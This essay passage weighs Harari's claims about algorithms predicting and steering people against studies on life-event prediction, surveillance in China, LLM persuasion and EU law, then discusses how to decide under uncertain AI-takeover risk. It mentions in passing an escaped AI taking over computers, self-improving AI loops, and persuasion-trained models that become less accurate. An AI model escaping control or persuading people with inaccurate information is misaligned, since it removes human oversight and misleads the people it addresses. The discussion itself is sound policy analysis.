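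Cantrell and colleagues did not test language models, which might use what they have learned from human writing to find patterns that other methods miss. The strongest evidence that they can comes from *LifeSentence* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote out the lives of about 65,000 people in a long-running German survey as sequences of events and trained a language model to continue them. It predicted the type of the next event correctly in 61.6% of cases, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method, and both the event and the person's age in 35.3%, compared with 15.0%. This is a real improvement, mainly in timing. But some events are easy to predict because they almost always follow others, as the end of military service follows its start, and the model still got the event or the age wrong in nearly two-thirds of cases.

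Language models have done less well at imitating particular people. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave a language model each participant's answers to more than 500 questions and asked it to answer new questions as that person would. Across 19 studies, the correlation between these "digital twins" and the participants' real answers averaged only about 0.20. A model given only 14 basic facts, such as age, sex and income, averaged 0.145, so the twins captured differences between people slightly better. On a scale where 1 means that every answer matches, the twins scored 0.748, the model with basic facts 0.746, and random answers 0.629. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), four language models predicted life satisfaction in 64 countries less accurately than ordinary regression did. The four were small or are now old, so newer models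 may do better.

The test most relevant to Harari's claim concerned births. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register*, data, describe a contest in which 147 researchers used information up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some teams had government records on nearly six million people, covering family, work, income and housing, though not medical treatment. The contest used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of predicted parents who had a child) with recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified):

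F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The best model using government records had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, for an F1 of 0.59. A language model trained on the records scored 0.57. The best model using a survey of fewer than 1,400 people with known outcomes scored 0.76. The scores of 0.59 and 0.76 are not directly comparable, because births were more common in the survey sample. But when Sivak and colleagues tested both models on the same people, the government-records model still did worse.

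The survey had an advantage because it included questions about whether and when people intended to have children. Predictions based on those answers alone had an F1 score of 0.64. When Sivak and colleagues removed the answers from two of the best models, the models' accuracy fell substantially, and nothing else in the survey made up for the loss. So the participants knew something important about their own futures that decades of official records did not reveal. An algorithm that combined their answers with other data predicted births better than the answers alone, but it still relied on participants to report their intentions.

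More data would not remove all the errors. Sivak and colleagues simulated a population in which the predictor had data on everyone's age, partner and intentions, leaving only biological chance, such as the month in which a couple conceives. The highest possible F1 was between 0.86 and 0.96, depending on the dataset and on how many births come from failed contraception. Actual predictions still score far below that, and better data might partly close the gap.

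A weak prediction can still be worth money. If 1% of people buy a product and an algorithm picks out a group in which 1.5% will buy it, each advertisement shown to that group sells 50% more, even though the algorithm is wrong about 98.5% of the people in the group. Zuboff's forecast therefore requires much less accurate algorithms than Harari's. A company can profit from small differences in how likely people are to buy across millions of customers, but an algorithm that advises one person on whom to marry has to be right about that person.

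### Steering behaviour

China's social credit system is the standard example of steering by algorithm. In 2014 the country's cabinet published a plan to build the system by 2020. Many Western accounts described a single score for every citizen, calculated from constant surveillance, that would determine who could travel, borrow money or get a good job. In 2018 US Vice President Mike Pence called it an Orwellian plan to control almost every part of life.

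Researchers who examined the system, such as Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School and Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, found a loose collection of government records and blacklists, much of it concerned with companies, rather than a national score. The best-known blacklist names people who have failed to obey a court judgment, often an order to pay a debt, and prevents them from buying plane and high-speed train tickets. The penalty is harsh, and by mid-2019 the authorities had reported blocking about 27 million plane ticket purchases. But people are put on the list because of a court case, not because an algorithm has predicted what they will do. Some cities also tried awarding points for good conduct, but these experiments did not grow into a national score.

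Events in Xinjiang, in western China, came much closer to the forecast. Police there used a data platform to pick out people for investigation, most of them Uyghurs and other Muslims. In 2019 Human Rights Watch analysed the platform's phone app and found that it directed officers to investigate people for things such as using an unusual amount of electricity. Some of the people it flagged were detained.

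Electricity use is very poor evidence of a crime, but a government can control people by force without good predictions. Suppose 100 people in a population of 10 million are planning an attack, and an algorithm classifies both plotters and innocent people correctly 99% of the time. It flags 99 of the plotters and about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one in a thousand flagged people is guilty. An honest court could do little with such a list, but a government willing to detain innocent people can use it to frighten everyone into changing their behaviour.

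Researchers can study persuasion, a gentler way to steer people, in controlled experiments. In 2025 Francesco Salvi and colleagues reported a trial in which 900 people debated online with either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political party, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. Without those facts, it had no clear advantage over people. This supports the idea that personal data makes machines better at influencing people.

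In a much larger set of experiments the same year, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, nearly 77,000 people discussed political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive, while using personal data to tailor its arguments had smaller effects. The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a great deal of information, and the most persuasive versions were also less accurate. These results are worrying for public debate, but they weaken the link between monitoring and steering, since a machine that argues well can change people's minds without knowing much about them. People in experiments have also agreed to hear the arguments, whereas voters and customers can ignore them.

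### Limits set by law

The EU's AI Act has banned several kinds of monitoring since February 2025. It forbids companies and governments from social scoring, which means using scores based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics to treat them badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they did. It also bans building face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet, and systems that infer emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who used Harari's biometric bracelet to detect disloyal feelings would therefore be breaking the law.

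These rules have gaps. The Act does not cover national security, and it lets police use live face recognition in public for certain serious cases. Many of the tools in the OECD's survey don't use AI, so the Act does not apply to them. A separate EU directive requires openness about algorithms that manage platform workers, such as delivery riders. The Joint Research Centre argues that the debate should extend to ordinary employees managed by similar systems. Desmarais reports that unions want a new directive because they are struggling to negotiate over the software. The OECD describes a patchwork in the United States of enforcement by different agencies and state and local rules.

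Laws can also fail because nobody enforces them. The Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, but collecting a fine from a company with no office in Europe is difficult. Even so, the laws are a reason to doubt any forecast that better technology will automatically lead to general monitoring. How far monitoring spreads will differ between countries with much the same technology.

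### Whether knowledge brings authority

Harari goes further and predicts that an algorithm that knows people better than they know themselves will gain authority over them. His example is again the navigation app. He says in Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls* that after a couple of years of following Google Maps, a driver no longer knows the city and keeps the authority to choose a route only in theory.

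The example shows that people can become dependent on an algorithm, but not that they do so because it has information about them. Google Maps is useful because it has data on roads and traffic, and it needs very little information about the driver's mind. Accurate information about a person also doesn't bring authority by itself. A bathroom scale measures a man's weight more accurately than he could guess it, but he still decides what to eat.

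In Harari's other example, from Noema, a bank or an employer rejects an applicant based on an algorithm's output and then cannot explain why. The bank, not the applicant, has given the algorithm authority over the applicant, and it may do so because the software is cheap and consistent, even if it predicts poorly. Cantrell and colleagues note that public bodies already use predictive models in child protection and criminal justice. Salganik and colleagues therefore recommend that before policymakers use a complex model, they check whether it is accurate enough for its purpose and better than a simple one.

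In the OECD's survey, about 60% of managers who use such software said that it improved their decisions. They gave greater autonomy as one of the reasons, which is the opposite of what Harari's forecast suggests. But 28% saw unclear responsibility for wrong decisions as a problem, and 27% said the same of being unable to follow the software's reasoning. A manager who cannot understand the reasoning behind a recommendation has little basis for overruling it. Managers may also lose influence without noticing, so their own reports cannot settle whether they have lost it.

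Harari is therefore probably right that authority can pass to algorithms gradually and without a revolt, but he gives too much weight to self-knowledge as the cause. Convenience, cost and heavy workloads can shift decisions to systems that know people quite badly, as happened at the software company whose programmers stopped reviewing much of their code. So the shift is easier in organisations than he suggests, but there is less reason to expect it in private choices such as marriage, where no employer or bank makes the decision.

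### From monitoring to succession

In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Harari called the shift in authority a particularly important sign that very different beings will replace *Homo sapiens*.

A sign is weak evidence for a forecast if it would probably have appeared even if the forecast were false. Advertisers want customers, employers want to know when staff are working, and governments want to find criminals or dissidents, so they would all collect data even if people stayed in charge permanently. Suppose somebody gives succession a 10% chance, and thinks today's level of monitoring had a 95% chance of arising if succession is coming and a 90% chance if it isn't. Seeing the monitoring should raise their estimate only to about 10.5%.

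Algorithmic monitoring also has little to do with the route to succession that Harari described at the Carnegie Council, in which people upgrade themselves. Records of where people go and what they buy don't enable engineers to redesign a brain.

Monitoring could contribute more to gradual disempowerment. Surveillance helps rulers find the organisers of a strike or mutiny before it starts, which reduces the public's influence even while rulers still need soldiers and workers. If AI later replaced those soldiers and workers, the public would have lost both its bargaining power and much of its ability to resist. But in Xinjiang, and in the companies Zuboff describes, people decide whom to watch and what to do with the results. Their power over others could grow for decades without passing to machines. The successor claim would follow only if they lost control of the monitoring themselves, and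 neither the workplace surveys nor the prediction contests measure whether they are losing it.

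## How much weight an uncertain forecast should carry in decisions

Governments and companies are already deciding how to build and regulate AI, though nobody has shown whether people will keep control of it. They can prepare for a machine successor without believing that one will come. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article on how the public discusses risk, defends the basic risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Military planners follow this rule when they prepare for a war over Taiwan that they consider unlikely. The rule gives a reason to pay attention to a forecast, but it doesn't determine how much money or freedom people should give up because of it.

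### The expected cost of ignoring a risk

The usual method multiplies the loss an event would cause by its probability. If p is the probability, L the loss and e the share of the risk that a precaution removes, then

most worth spending = p × e × L.

Suppose a lasting loss of human control would cost $1,000 trillion, which is less than the world now produces in ten years. A precaution that works half the time has an effectiveness, e, of 50%.

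| Probability of the loss | Precaution always works | Works half the time | Works one time in a hundred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $500 billion | $10 billion |
| 1% | $10 trillion | $5 trillion | $100 billion |
| 10% | $100 trillion | $50 trillion | $1 trillion |

A precaution's effectiveness matters as much as the probability of the risk, but surveys of AI researchers provide little information about effectiveness. A measure with a 1% chance of averting a 10% risk justifies the same $1 trillion in spending as a measure certain to avert a 0.1% risk. Each further measure is worth less than the one before. If one measure halves a 1% risk, it is worth at most $5 trillion, and a second that halves the remaining risk is worth at most $2.5 trillion.

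Precautions can also backfire. For example, a ban in one country might move the research to a less careful one. If a measure has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth, it cuts the risk by 2% on average, which is worth at most $200 billion if the risk is 1%. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the measure is worth nothing, however large the risk is.

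A single probability can also mislead if forecasters don't say what response they assumed. A reader gave the example of an asteroid in a comment on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for Earth, governments would try to deflect it, so a forecaster who expected them to succeed would report a low risk. An official who then cancelled the mission because the risk was low would let the asteroid hit.

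### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The table treats the loss as a fixed sum. Some people put it far higher, because extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If the loss is a million times larger, a probability of one in a billion justifies as much spending as 0.1% did before. If the loss has no limit, any probability above zero can outweigh every other concern.

Yudkowsky described the problem in 2007 in *Pascal's Mugging*, in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to kill an unimaginably large number of people if refused. The number in the threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks, so an AI that multiplied the two might pay. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story with Blaise Pascal, who had argued that even a small chance of heaven makes it rational to believe in God. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra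 days of happy life in return for Pascal's wallet. Pascal thinks the chance that he will deliver is one in ten quadrillion. Because Pascal values happy days by adding them up, the offer has an expected value of 100 days (10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶). He values that far more than his wallet, so he hands it over. Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, gives the mugger a more respectable argument, based on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

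The simplest reply is that the case for preparing doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* criticizes people for applying the label to any case with high stakes. The median estimates from surveys and tournaments run from 0.38% to 10%, far above one in ten quadrillion. This reply works better for a government than for a single donor, whose $100 has almost no chance of making the difference. The entry compares such efforts to voting, since one vote is also very unlikely to decide an election.

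People can also ignore every probability below some threshold. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* proposes this but acknowledges that the choice of threshold is a little arbitrary. A threshold can also hide real dangers. A factory with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster each day has about a 3.6% chance of disaster over a century, but an operator who dismissed each day's risk would never make the factory safer.

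The LessWrong entry *Pascal's Mugging* explains a correction that Hanson suggested. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of a trillion others, so anyone who seems to be in that position should divide the probability by about a trillion. This cancels the size of the stakes and so defeats the mugger's argument. The correction counts most against arguments that rest on vast future populations, who cannot affect us in return, and least against precautions people take to protect themselves.

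*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, by Beckstead and Thomas, shows that every rule for weighing small chances of enormous payoffs has an unwelcome consequence. Imagine starting with a certain prize and being offered a series of trades, each of which makes the prize vastly better but 1% less likely to arrive. Each trade looks worth taking, but after a thousand of them the chance of getting anything is about 1 in 23,000. Accepting them all is reckless, but stopping at any point is timid, because it means turning down an enormous gain to avoid a slight extra risk. The only alternative is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, A must be better than C.

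Officials deciding about AI can be somewhat reluctant to act on tiny probabilities, even when the stakes are enormous. A 0.1% probability that machines will replace humanity justifies substantial spending even if officials count only people alive today, so they don't need the argument about future generations.

### Planning by scenario

Officials can also plan without agreeing on a probability. Sarma and colleagues recommend in their RAND report that governments treat forecasts of AGI as scenarios. Planners would choose plausible, highly consequential futures for which their institutions are unprepared, then work out a response to each. They would begin with measures that help whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as hiring staff who can test AI systems. *Radical Optionality* likewise argues for building governments' capacity to act, because nobody knows what very powerful AI will be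 able to do.

A common argument is that governments should plan for the earliest dates, since being unprepared is worse than preparing too soon. Sarma and colleagues accept this for security measures but warn that it can justify almost any spending, because anyone can defend an extra measure by pointing to a catastrophe. The harm from bad regulation is also hard to see, because nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued.

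Sarma and colleagues want planners to name in advance the developments that would make them reconsider. One is an AI system that completes, without help, software projects lasting several weeks. Different policies call for different evidence. Security measures should follow the demonstration of a dangerous ability, even if the system has not been released, while help for workers can wait until job losses are measured. But governments need years to set up unemployment insurance and retraining, so they have to start building these programs before the losses appear.

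These triggers would prompt a review rather than an automatic response. AI systems have passed professional exams and beaten tests meant to last for years, yet no single milestone changed policy much. Sarma and colleagues conclude from this that people cannot specify the right response so far ahead. But their proposal may have a weakness, since officials who ignored past milestones could also ignore a call for review.

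Forecasts also affect what they predict. Gordon Moore called his law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because chipmakers knew that any company that didn't keep pace with it would fall behind its competitors. The industry also used the law as a baseline for its joint plans. Similarly, a forecast that AGI is near can attract money and staff to the companies trying to build it, or provoke regulation that delays it. Investment by people who have read the forecasts isn't independent evidence for them, so investment is a weaker signal of progress than Sarma and colleagues suggest.

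Language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the RAND report. The human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The report still repeats at least one error, Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts, which Grace had corrected ten years earlier. Human authors make such mistakes too. Readers can judge the report's recommendations by their reasoning, but they should check its summaries of other studies.

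### The case against using the probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities at all. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the record of small impacts. But there are no similar past events and no tested theory for extinction caused by AI, so forecasters have to guess, and their guesses differ widely. In the Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of such an extinction at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it close to zero.

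A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't show whether their estimates of rare dangers are reliable, because someone could exaggerate those dangers for a whole career and still have excellent scores. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one of them never reports less than 1%, even when the true probability is one in a million. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, very few events are rare enough to expose the difference. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to show which forecaster is better under one standard scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

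They also make a political argument. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's hunch doesn't provide one.

But a government that refuses to use a probability still makes a decision that depends on one. By the formula above, a measure that costs C is worth buying if

p > C ÷ (e × L).

If the potential loss is $1,000 trillion, a $10 billion research programme that removes 1% of the risk is worthwhile when the probability of that loss exceeds 0.1%. A halt to AI development that cost $20 trillion and removed half the risk would need a probability above 4%. Both the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI researchers' 10% would justify the programme, but only the 10% would justify the halt. The unreliability of the estimates therefore matters most for expensive or coercive measures, which are Narayanan and Kapoor's main target. They recommend policies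 that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader replied that if all estimates here are so uncertain, they can't be confident of that one either.

### Resilience, and an exception

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, which underlies the successor claim. They instead treat AI as a "normal" technology, which can still transform society, as electricity and the internet did. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they make resilience their general approach to catastrophic risk. They add that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be normal.

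In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan apply the idea of resilience, the ability to withstand harm and adapt to it, to attacks that use AI. Hospitals and power companies could use AI to find weaknesses in their own computers, and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen the requests. They contrast these measures with controls on who may have the technology. Nuclear controls are partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. They admit that governments have invested little in resilience, because it requires many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president can restrict companies with a single order.

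Most of these measures would be worth having at any probability of succession. However, resilience works best against damage people can repair, and a lasting loss of control is by definition irreparable. Resilience could still make such a loss less likely, for example by making computers harder for an escaped AI to take over.

Narayanan now allows for an important exception to the normal-technology view. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 conference talk, he said that the view holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. In a September note, he argued that Anthropic's figures on AI-led research don't show that an intelligence explosion is near, because people still do the work that nobody can specify as a task. He thinks this human bottleneck helps people stay in control. A fully closed loop of self-improvement could remove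 it, and he considers such loops a more important and practical target for regulation than computing power.

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor told governments to reject restrictions on AI development. A rule against closed loops would restrict one form of development before anyone had shown that it causes harm. Narayanan still disagrees with *AI 2027* about speed. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, he expects AI's effects to take decades, but he calls threats to humanity's existence a valid worry. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, advises other sceptics not to dismiss the forecast of imminent superintelligence, partly because many well-informed people take it seriously. He separates the direction of change from its speed and scale.

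### Whether the forecast distracts from present harms

Some critics object to the attention the forecast receives. In 2023 the journal Nature told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already causes harm. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people care less about the harm it already causes.

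Three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Participants outside the control group each saw five news headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate harms or the benefits of AI. The control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in a single style so that differences in wording would not affect the results. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter.

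Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In every group, participants considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

In one contrary result, from the second experiment, people who had read about existential risks rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so a few misleading results were likely.

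The experiments are good evidence against a simple form of the charge, in which reading about extinction makes people stop worrying about bias. They don't test whether the forecast diverts money, research or lawmakers' time. Participants can rate two dangers highly without choosing between them, but a parliament that works on one bill for a month has less time for others. Reading five headlines once is also different from following the news for years, and the participants were members of the public, not the officials and funders who set priorities.

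The forecast may also be a poor way to win public support. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a study of messages about AI with 1,063 respondents, found that warnings about jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, while warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A campaigner who believes the successor claim may therefore do more to address it by talking about jobs and children instead.

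### Institutional responses in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio led with the backing of more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. The report leaves the choice of policy to them.

AI companies have started to accept some limits in principle. In a September statement that Narayanan quotes, OpenAI said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it is safe. The same month, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators, and Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment.

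The US government has refused to slow AI development. The Associated Press reported in late September that President Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI. He and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Believing the forecast would not necessarily change his policy, because a government that expects AI to decide its rivalry with China may treat the same prediction as a reason to go faster.
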